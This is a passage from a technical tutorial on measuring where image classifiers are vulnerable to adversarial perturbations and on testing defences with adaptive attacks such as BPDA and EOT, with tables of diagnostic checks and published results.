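The attacks give the tester a robust accuracy and, for each image on which the network failed, a perturbation that can help explain the failure. Wiyatno and colleagues compare adversarial examples to the optical illusions that psychologists use to study human vision, nicknamed "the psychologists' microelectrode" for their precision. The tester can use the perturbations to find out what kind of image detail the attack exploits and pick a countermeasure that acts on it.

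### Where in the image

An input-gradient map shows which pixels affect the answer most. For each test image, the tester computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes absolute values, sums them over the colour channels and displays the result with larger values brighter. Under a small L∞ budget ε, the best perturbation raises the loss by about ε × Σ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i, so a region's share of that sum is roughly its share of the damage an attacker can do. If a traffic sign fills 20% of the picture and holds 30% of the sum, the attacker gets about 70% of the effect from the background, and cropping each image to the sign is worth trying. Running PGD twice, once changing only the sign and once changing only the background, would check the estimate.

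A JSMA map shows which pixels matter for one wrong answer, so the tester counts how often the attack picks each position over several hundred images. With centred pictures such as handwritten digits, the counts might be highest in the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. In ordinary photographs, objects appear in different places, so the tester has to record positions relative to the object. If the chosen pixels are mostly isolated, a median filter is an obvious candidate for the defence, because it replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes isolated extreme values.

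Gradient maps of standard models are often hard to read. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) warn against smoothing them until they outline the object, because a map that makes sense to people leaves out any patterns the network uses that mean nothing to them. A nearly blank map can also be misleading, since gradient masking produces one too.

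### Few large changes or many small ones

An L∞ attack usually changes most pixels by the maximum allowed, and JSMA changes a few pixels completely, regardless of the network. An L2 attack such as Carlini–Wagner can spread its change or concentrate it, so the shape of its perturbations depends more on the network. The tester squares the change to each value, sorts the squares from largest to smallest and counts how many are needed to reach 90% of the total. A count of 60 out of 3,072 means the change is concentrated in a few pixels, while a count of 2,000 means it is spread over the image.

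Testing under one norm is not enough, as two invented networks show. Each takes 3,072 pixel values, and in each the absolute gradient entries sum to 30.72. In network A every entry is 0.01. In network B 16 entries are 1.92 and the rest are zero. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.96 for both. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it is 0.28 for A and 3.84 for B. Changing ten values by 0.5 each, an L0 attack, gives 0.05 for A and 9.6 for B. A test at 8/255 alone could therefore easily miss how exposed B is to a few large changes. These figures are linear estimates, which become unreliable for changes as large as 0.5, so the tester still has to run attacks in all three norms.

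The units of the three norms can't be converted into each other, so the raw budgets don't show whether a network is weaker in L0 than in L∞. It is more useful to compare two networks, or one network before and after a change, under each norm separately. Weakness to a few large changes suggests median filtering as a defence, while weakness to many small ones suggests rounding the colours to fewer bits or adversarial training in the L∞ norm.

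### Fine or coarse detail

The Fourier transform breaks any image down into wave patterns, or stripes of various widths and directions, and computes how much of each pattern the image contains. Wide stripes have low frequency and represent broad areas of light and colour, while narrow stripes have high frequency and represent edges and grain.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used these patterns to test which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They added a single wave of fixed L2 length to each test image, with a random sign in each colour channel, and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every wave and plotted the results as a Fourier heat map, a square with one cell per wave. The lowest frequencies are in the centre, and each cell's colour shows the error rate. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 images and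 waves of L2 length 4, more than twice the maximum that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. On ImageNet, the L2 length was 15.7.

The standard models made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network and one trained on images with random noise did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the very lowest. Yin and colleagues checked this by adding random noise only in a narrow low-frequency band, and the standard model made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. They also trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and reached 50% when only fine detail that people can barely see was left. Both kinds of information evidently help with classification, so it makes sense that a standard model would use both.

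A heat map takes a lot of computation. Opposite cells show the same wave, but a 32 by 32 image still has about 500 different waves, so testing 1,000 images takes about half a million classifications. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) instead apply the Fourier transform to the input gradient, which needs one backward pass per image. This estimates how much a small amount of each wave would change the loss. The estimate has the same weaknesses as any gradient map, whereas the heat map records actual errors.

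The waves in a heat map are fixed in advance, so the map mostly describes average behaviour. To learn what an attacker could do at some frequency, the tester needs a band-limited attack. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, built one by changing a single line of PGD. They use the discrete cosine transform D, a relative of the Fourier transform, and a mask M that is 1 for the permitted frequencies and 0 for the rest. Each step becomes

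α · sign(D⁻¹(M ⊙ D(∇ₓL)))

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The program converts the gradient to frequencies, deletes the forbidden ones, converts back and takes the sign as usual. Taking the sign lets some of the change leak out of the band. An L2 version divides by the gradient's length instead and stays inside it. The output is a curve of robust accuracy against frequency, and its low points show where the network is easiest to attack.

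If the weak band is at high frequencies, smoothing or compression is the natural defence to try, but tests with the filter in place are needed to show whether it protects the network. Adversarial training with perturbations confined to the weak band is another option. Maiya and colleagues trained 64 networks on each of three datasets, one network for each frequency in their transform. The networks generally withstood attacks at the frequency they had trained on. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies withstood a narrower range.

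The heat map is less useful for choosing how to train a network. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, which is mostly low-frequency. The heat map improved at low frequencies, but accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Many early defences assumed that adversarial changes must be in an image's fine detail because people cannot see them, so blurring or JPEG compression should remove them. Maiya and colleagues reject this reasoning. They say that the early successes of such filters came mostly from CIFAR-10 and did not carry over well to larger images.

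Maiya and colleagues' measurements differ sharply between datasets. On CIFAR-10, attacks on a standard model worked best at high frequencies, and adversarial training reversed this pattern. On ImageNet and a reduced version called Tiny ImageNet, standard models were already most sensitive at low to middle frequencies. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The difference remained when they shrank the larger images, and a second convolutional design gave the same result, so they concluded that the frequencies at which a model is most sensitive depend on the dataset.

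Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 model were spread about evenly across frequencies. They describe these perturbations as more high-frequency because they are comparing them with natural images, in which low frequencies dominate. They also concluded that removing fine detail should not stop a determined attacker, because the standard model was weak at nearly every frequency and an attacker would easily find errors by searching among coarse patterns.

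Later work supports the dependence on data but finds that the network's design also matters. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies and Tiny ImageNet models mainly to low ones, and attributed this pattern to both the dataset and the model. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. They made adversarial examples, removed the high frequencies, and then restored them step by step. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks' accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the finest detail returned. The transformers' accuracy began to fall at much lower frequencies. Maiya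 and colleagues had tested only convolutional designs, so they could not have seen this difference.

The 40% figure comes from attackers who did not know about the filter, so it is evidence of where PGD put its changes, not that filtering works. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the perturbations for a standard transformer contained less high-frequency change on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which is also consistent with the dataset effect. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran band-limited PGD on models that process images and text together, at ε = 8/255 on 400 samples. The low-frequency and high-frequency attacks were within about three points of each other on both measures of success. A tester should therefore measure the spectrum on their own network and images rather than rely on a CIFAR-10 paper.

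### Texture or shape

A cat in an ordinary photograph has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two a network used. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated them with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another. They gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin and showed it to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat. Across images whose shape and texture came from different classes, standard ImageNet networks mostly followed texture, while people mostly followed shape. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet redrawn so that texture no longer predicted the class, it learned to rely on shape.

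The usual summary of such a test is the shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it as the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. This ratio excludes answers that match neither, so a network that gives 150 shape answers, 350 texture answers and 500 others has the same shape bias, 30%, as one that gives 3, 7 and 990. The tester should therefore report all three counts.

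Critics doubt that the conflict images separate shape from texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the "texture" also carries colour and pieces of outline, and that the answer format in the human experiment may have nudged unsure participants towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* gives examples of the same leakage. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes a more basic point. A conflict image shows which cue wins when the two disagree, but they don't disagree in ordinary images, and a network that follows texture in a conflict may still have learned shape well. *ImageNet-trained CNNs* and *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance* instead measure reliance by suppression, in which the tester weakens one cue in ordinary images and measures how far accuracy falls.

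These objections weaken the claim that convolutional networks ignore shape more than they weaken the test's use for comparing two networks on the same images. If a network does rely on texture, possible defences include training on repainted images and smoothing away surface detail. But repainting changes an image far more than a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows, so a higher shape bias is not evidence of higher robust accuracy at that budget.

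### Error rates by class

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one class, so the tester computes clean and robust accuracy separately for each class, then tabulates the true labels against the labels the network gave under attack. An untargeted attack fills this table with the mistakes that are easiest to cause. If only certain mistakes benefit an attacker, a targeted attack is more informative. For example, the tester of a filter against indecent pictures needs to know how often an indecent picture can pass as harmless.

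Robust accuracy per class is unreliable when each class has few test images. If ten classes all had a true robust accuracy of 31% and the test used about 100 images of each, the best and worst would typically differ by about 14 points by chance. With 1,000 images per class, the gap would shrink to about 4.5 points. If a class is weaker than chance would explain, it may help to collect more training images of it or give it more weight in adversarial training. If the attacks swap two classes that the application doesn't need to tell apart, merging them does no harm.

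### Features or faults

All these measurements depend on the assumption that an attack exploits something the network has learned about images, rather than accidental flaws in one network. Ilyas and colleagues argued for this view and defined its terms precisely. For two classes labelled y = +1 and −1, a feature is any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. If the average is 0.3 and the attacker can shift f by 0.5 on every image, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

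To show that such features exist, they trained networks on images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, say a cat, and choose another class, say dog.
2. Use a small perturbation to make a standard model classify the cat as a dog.
3. Store the picture with the label "dog", though people still see a cat.
4. Train a new network from scratch on a full set of such pictures and test it on clean, correctly labelled images.

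When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that learned what people see in those pictures would get clean images systematically wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. The perturbations must have contained patterns that are associated with the target class in clean images too. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

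Gabriel Goh objected that a little visible evidence for the target class could leak into the random version. The stricter version largely answers this objection, because its visible evidence points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran raised a harder objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on those examples learn almost nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues got 11.3% and 7.8% with them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to keep a network vulnerable.

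Crawford and colleagues addressed this dispute by measuring how an attack on one network affects others. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs. A perturbation scores about 1 if it changes this average about as much as swapping the image for one of the target class would, which means it has altered features that any such network learns. A score near 0 means the average barely changed, so the attack exploited a quirk of one set of weights, which the researchers call an adversarial bug. The method depends on the copies having learned much the same features, which may not hold for every design or dataset.

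On a standard CIFAR-10 model, 39.6% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 at ε = 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore account for many failures at small budgets but almost none at the customary 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% still scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and the share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

The distinction affects which countermeasure to try. After random cropping, flipping, small rotations and colour changes, the network again gave the correct label for about 86% of perturbations designed as bugs, but for only 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. The attack did not account for these transformations, so even the 86% applies only to a static attack. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, reduced the share of low-scoring perturbations at 5/255 from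 14.5% to 3.8%, but robust accuracy stayed at 0.7%. The average L∞ change needed to alter the shared features was 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without this method, and 0.051 (about 13/255) after adversarial training.

Another possible defence is to clean the training data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, the resulting network kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that the new network had still learned from the cleaned images. This fits a suggestion in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features are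 small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, so they are hard to separate out. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should count as features, arguing that truly useful features should also let a network learn good general representations of images. That would limit their usefulness, but it wouldn't help a defender whose classifier already uses them.

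### Do robust networks use the features people use?

If adversarial training removes a network's reliance on patterns people can't see, the remaining features might be the ones people use. Earlier experiments offer some support for this. When researchers made images on which a standard and an adversarially trained network disagreed, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. For each pair of networks, a search program adjusted the input of an image generator until the two networks confidently classified the generated image differently, such as one as a lion and the other as a race car.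 Sixty people each chose between the two labels for a subset of the 1,008 resulting images, with ten people judging each image.

Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice among the other viewers matched a person's choice in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. The average agreement over all four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers and exactly one of them agrees with whatever a person chooses. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did.

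Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Strong robust networks disagree about these images, so agreement on ordinary photographs may well be higher. Among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants significantly more often, though a modest relation could go undetected in such a small group. All the networks had the same threat model, and Reznik and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of robustness would give the same result.

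Their explanation is that adversarial training constrains the network's outputs only within a small distance of natural images. Robust networks can then share some features with people and still draw different boundaries between classes. A tester who has chosen adversarial training can't assume that the network will fail only where a person would.

### From finding to candidate countermeasure

| Measurement | Procedure | Output | Possible finding | Candidate to test |
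|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient map | Take the size of the loss gradient at each pixel | Brightness map for each image | Much of the effect lies in the background | Crop to the object |
| JSMA map | Count the pixels changed for each target class | Map of counts | A few isolated pixels decide the answer | Median filter |
| L0, L2 and L∞ attacks | Run all three and measure how concentrated the L2 changes are | Accuracy curve for each norm and a pixel count | Few large changes, or many small ones | Median filter for few; colour rounding or L∞ adversarial training for many |
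| Fourier heat map | Add one wave at a time | Square of error rates, low frequencies in the centre | Errors mainly from fine detail | Smoothing, compression or training with noise |
| Band-limited attack | Run PGD with a frequency mask | Robust accuracy for each band | One band is much weaker | Adversarial training in that band |
| Texture–shape conflict | Repaint one class with another's surface | Counts of shape, texture and other answers | Texture usually wins | Training on repainted images |
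| Errors by class | Attack equal numbers from each class | Table of true and predicted labels | One class or pair is weak | More data or training weight for that class; merge classes |
| Retrained copies | Show the adversarial examples to copies trained from new starting weights | Share of examples that affect the copies | Most do, so the features are shared | Adversarial training |

Each entry in the last column is a hypothesis, because the measurements describe only the attacks that the tester ran. Yin and colleagues note that the statistics of adversarial perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them. An unrestricted attack mostly changes the features that are easiest to exploit, so it gives little information about the next easiest. Suppose a cat picture has a score of 0.2, and negative scores mean "dog". An attack confined to fine detail can lower the score by 0.5, and one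 confined to coarse detail can lower it by 0.3. The perturbations from an unrestricted attack would consist mostly of fine detail, so the tester might decide to filter it out. The attacker would then switch to coarse detail and lower the score to −0.1, which still means "dog".

Defences can move a network's weak point in this way. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers several studies in which adversarial training made networks more robust to high-frequency perturbations but more vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

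The tester can anticipate part of this by repeating the attack without letting it change the suspected feature. If robust accuracy is 5% under the full attack and only 8% when the attack can't change fine detail, filtering out fine detail is unlikely to help much. If robust accuracy rises to 60%, the filter is worth building. The filtered network's robust accuracy may still differ from 60%, because the filter also alters clean images and any retraining changes the features the network uses. The attacker may also use a kind of change that none of the measurements covered, such as a slight rotation.

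## Repeating the test with the defence in place

With a candidate defence in place, the quickest second test would be to run the adversarial images from the first test through the network and count the errors. As the 100-pixel score showed, this count is a poor measure of robust accuracy, because an attacker can compute new images against the defended network.

Many of the old images also lie only just past the boundary between two classes, so almost any change to the system can move them back. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that compresses every image as a JPEG before classification. Its designers had attacked the network without the compression, using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. When Pintor's team repeated this, the defended network still classified 74% of the images correctly.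 Images from a stronger attack on the undefended network reduced that to 51%. When the attack took the compression into account, accuracy fell to 1%. (The network also had an output layer that interferes with gradients, which the last attack had to deal with as well.)

The old images, made to attack the undefended network, still have some use, because the tester can reject the defence at once if the defended network fails on them. Carlini and colleagues recommend this attack as one test among several, using images that the undefended network misclassifies with high confidence, since those are more likely to fool the defended network too. In a 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner also tested defences against an attacker unaware of them, but only to show that some failed even then. They regret not having made that explicit and discourage others from citing the paper in support of such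 tests.

### Building an adaptive attack

The tester first writes the defended system as a single function. If g is the preprocessing and f is the network, the function is f(g(x)), and the attack has to target all of it. The function also includes any detector, rejection threshold or rule for combining several networks. On ordinary images, it should give the same outputs as the deployed software.

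The next step is to compute the gradient on a few images and find whatever blocks it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three faults. "Shattered" gradients are missing or wrong because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is numerically unstable. "Stochastic" gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. Gradients vanish or explode when the defence runs a long loop, such as one that repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, so 50 rounds with a derivative of 0.5 each shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

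The attack also needs a loss that Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. A standard loss was inconsistent for the dummy-class networks described earlier because it counted "dummy cat" as an error although the software reported "cat". With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can return an image that the system classifies correctly.

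When a defence includes a detector, the attacker has to cause an error and avoid rejection. An attack on feature squeezing, for instance, must keep the network's outputs for the squeezed and unsqueezed inputs close together. Tramèr's team often found a simpler goal for such defences. They picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until it produced nearly the same values at some inner layer of the network. A detector that accepts the ordinary image is then likely to accept the altered one.

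All their attacks were simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. They started with something close to plain PGD on the whole system and added complexity only when that failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. Complicated defences often depended on only one or two of their parts, so the attacks could target those.

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a newly written attack on a network known to be weak, or on the defended network with the protective part removed. If the attack fails there, it is faulty.

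### An approximate gradient for a step that has none

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before computing the earlier 100-pixel score, in which every weight is +0.1 or −0.1. Values of 0.56, 0.57 and 0.63 all become 0.6. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. The program still rounds the pixels when it computes the score, but when it works backwards to find the gradient, it treats the rounding as if it had left each pixel unchanged. The derivative of this substitute is 1, so the gradient for each pixel is again its weight, and the attacker knows which pixels to raise and which to lower.

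At ε = 0.0314, lowering a pixel from 0.56 to 0.529 makes it round to 0.5 instead of 0.6, but lowering one from 0.62 to 0.589 has no effect because it still rounds to 0.6. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 31 of the 100 pixels cross a rounding boundary, and each of those lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The score therefore falls by about 0.31, the same as without the defence, so the rounding blocked the gradient but gave no protection on average.

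For any preprocessing g whose output resembles its input, the rule is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In a real network this gradient is only roughly right, so the attack usually needs more steps. The stand-in should replace the defence only in the backward calculation. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also used a stand-in for the forward calculation, the attack became much weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

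If the output doesn't resemble the input, the tester has to find a smooth function that behaves like the blocked step. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye's team replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a function that stays at zero up to the threshold and rises gradually above it. The encoding's designers had written an attack specially for it, which left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50% with ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that ε and to 0% at the full value.

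### Averaging over random choices

Some defences randomly transform the image or switch off random parts of the network each time it classifies an image. The attacker can know how these random changes are generated but can't predict the next one, so a perturbation has to work for most of them.

Suppose a defence picks one of three crops with equal probability, and for one pixel the gradient of the loss is +0.6 under the first crop, −0.1 under the second and −0.2 under the third. The average is +0.1, so raising the pixel's value raises the loss on average. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If it draws one crop at each step, it lowers the value two times out of three, so the value tends to fall when it should rise.

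Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, averages the gradients before taking the sign. For random transformations t₁ to tₙ, the program computes

(1/n) × Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

In this example, the average still comes out negative about 17% of the time with ten draws and less than 1% of the time with 100. Each draw requires another forward and backward pass, so the tester must trade accuracy against computing time.

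*Obfuscated Gradients* reports an attack on stochastic activation pruning, a defence that sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten of ten runs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%. A report on a random defence should state which criterion it uses, because the same image may get different labels in different runs.

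Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random choice to a single value. If the attack still fails, it has some other fault. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and measure how much the attack's success rate falls. Attacking a defence that is both random and non-differentiable requires EOT and BPDA together.

For a long loop, BPDA may again be enough. The tester can also search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. If a function h generates such images from an input z, then g(h(z)) = h(z), and the tester can take the gradient of f(h(z)) without differentiating through the loop.

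### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking isn't always deliberate or obvious from the design. The following checks compare results that should stand in a known order.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Check |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds where PGD fails | PGD should do at least as well with many small steps as FGSM does with one | Run both at the same ε, compare them image by image and plot the loss at each step |
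| A black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more | Run Square Attack and a transfer attack, then examine the images that only they break |
| Robust accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget | The attacker could substitute a picture of another class | Remove the limit on ε |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering robust accuracy | The attack has not converged | Double the number of steps and try at least ten random starts |
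| Random noise finds errors that PGD missed | A search guided by the gradient should beat a blind one | Try at least 100,000 random points per image on about 100 images |
| Robust accuracy does not fall as ε grows | A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation | Plot robust accuracy against ε |

An L∞ budget of ε = 0.5, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, is large enough for the unlimited-budget check. Carlini and colleagues point out that it lets an attacker turn any image plain grey. No classifier can do better than guessing at that budget, so accuracy above chance means the attack is failing.

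At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published case took a million. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, so the 5,000 that AutoAttack uses for Square Attack are a fairly mild black-box check. Extra steps may also improve an attack for a harmless reason, such as the original run being too short.

Before anyone had broken thermometer encoding, a black-box attack had already lowered its accuracy more than a white-box attack did, which suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. Adversarial images transferred from a different network lowered the accuracy to 67%, and BPDA later lowered it to 30%.

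A defence can pass all these checks and still mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat five of these signs as a sufficient test, although some defences that inject random noise mask gradients without showing them. One reason, which Carlini and colleagues had already noted, is that randomness also weakens gradient-free attacks. A black-box attack may therefore fail along with the white-box one, so the comparison between them looks normal.

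### Finding the fault in an attack

The signs in the table tell the tester that something is wrong but often not what. Pintor and colleagues connected six common faults to measurements that a program can make during the attack, and arranged them in the order in which to check them:

1. On ten images, check that the program can compute a gradient and that it isn't zero. If this fails, use BPDA.
2. On the same images, measure the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001. If it differs from the loss at the original image by 10% or more on average, average the gradients as in EOT.
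3. Run the attack on all the images. If the network misclassified an image at an earlier step but not at the last one, change the program so that it keeps the best result.
4. Check whether the best loss so far was still changing during the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range. If so, increase the step size or the number of steps.
5. If the attack used a substitute network, look for images that fool the substitute but not the defended system. The attack probably left out part of the defence.
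6. If none of these faults appears and the attack still fails, remove the limit on ε for ten images. If it fails even then, try a different loss.

The third fault affected ordinary attack software. According to the researchers, the PGD programs in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, then the four most-used libraries, all returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still listed unverified implementations among the causes of unreliable tests, along with mismatched models and uneven computing budgets.

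Pintor's team tried the procedure on defences for which most of the published robust accuracies were already known to be wrong. The table shows five of these defences, each tested on 100 images. The APGD columns give accuracy separately for each of AutoAttack's two losses.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
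| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The causes were different. Defensive distillation drives the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient disappears, much like multiplying the last layer by ten in the earlier example. The attack on ensemble diversity had run for too few steps, 10 instead of 100. Deep neural rejection has an extra class for suspicious images, and the original attack sometimes got stuck there. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

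Neither APGD loss was reliable alone, but the better of the two came within two points of the repaired attack on most of the defences. The exceptions were k-winners-take-all and JPEG compression. On JPEG compression, the best automatic attack left 51% accuracy and the repaired one left 1%. Automatic attacks can correct a poor step size or avoid a badly scaled loss, but these results suggest that they do much worse when the defence has damaged the gradient.

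As a control, the researchers ran PGD on a standard model (0% robust accuracy) and an adversarially trained one (48%), and neither run set off an indicator. But APGD set off the sixth indicator on all six other networks they tested, including high-ranking adversarially trained ones. They concluded that the published evaluations of these networks were unreliable. That seems too strong, because the indicator used only ten images per network and tested attacks with no limit on ε, which may get stuck far outside the budget of 8/255. The researchers did not show that a better attack would lower the networks' accuracy at 8/255.

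### The record of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were said to withstand attackers with full access but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partially, under each paper's own threat model. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two, both forms of adversarial training. The better of these kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and its designers had already run all the checks for masking that the researchers recommend.

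Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen of the defences they examined from major conferences. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, although the techniques needed for a better attack were already well known.

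The team chose the thirteen papers to cover a variety of ideas, so the failure of all thirteen defences is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. The team did not drop any papers after seeing the results. In most cases its attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline network without the defence. The team says some of the ideas could still help in another form, but that only a strong adaptive test could establish this.

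Several of the thirteen defences combined a new idea with adversarial training and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding had also reduced robustness: with adversarial training it kept 30% accuracy at ε = 0.031, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The network with the encoding had trained on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one. A tester who adds a defence to an adversarially trained network should therefore also test the network without it.

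### RobustBench and its limits

If every defence needs its own attack, comparing defences is slow and depends on the tester's skill. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of the same name that avoids much of this difficulty by restricting which networks it accepts. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, must give the same output every time for the same image, and must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient.

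The organisers say that no standard attack works reliably on defences that break the rules, and they are willing to relax the rules if one appears. Designers must also publish a paper on their method and share the trained network, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. If another attack gives a lower robust accuracy, the ranking shows that figure as well.

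RobustBench's rules exclude much input preprocessing from the ranking because it involves rounding or random choices. The exclusion doesn't show that these defences are weak, but anyone considering one can't take a ready-made figure from RobustBench and has to build an adaptive attack to test it.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if it detects randomness or zero gradients, or if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. The last warning was added because of a k-winners-take-all network whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with Square Attack accounting for more than ten points of the reduction. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy to 7.40%.

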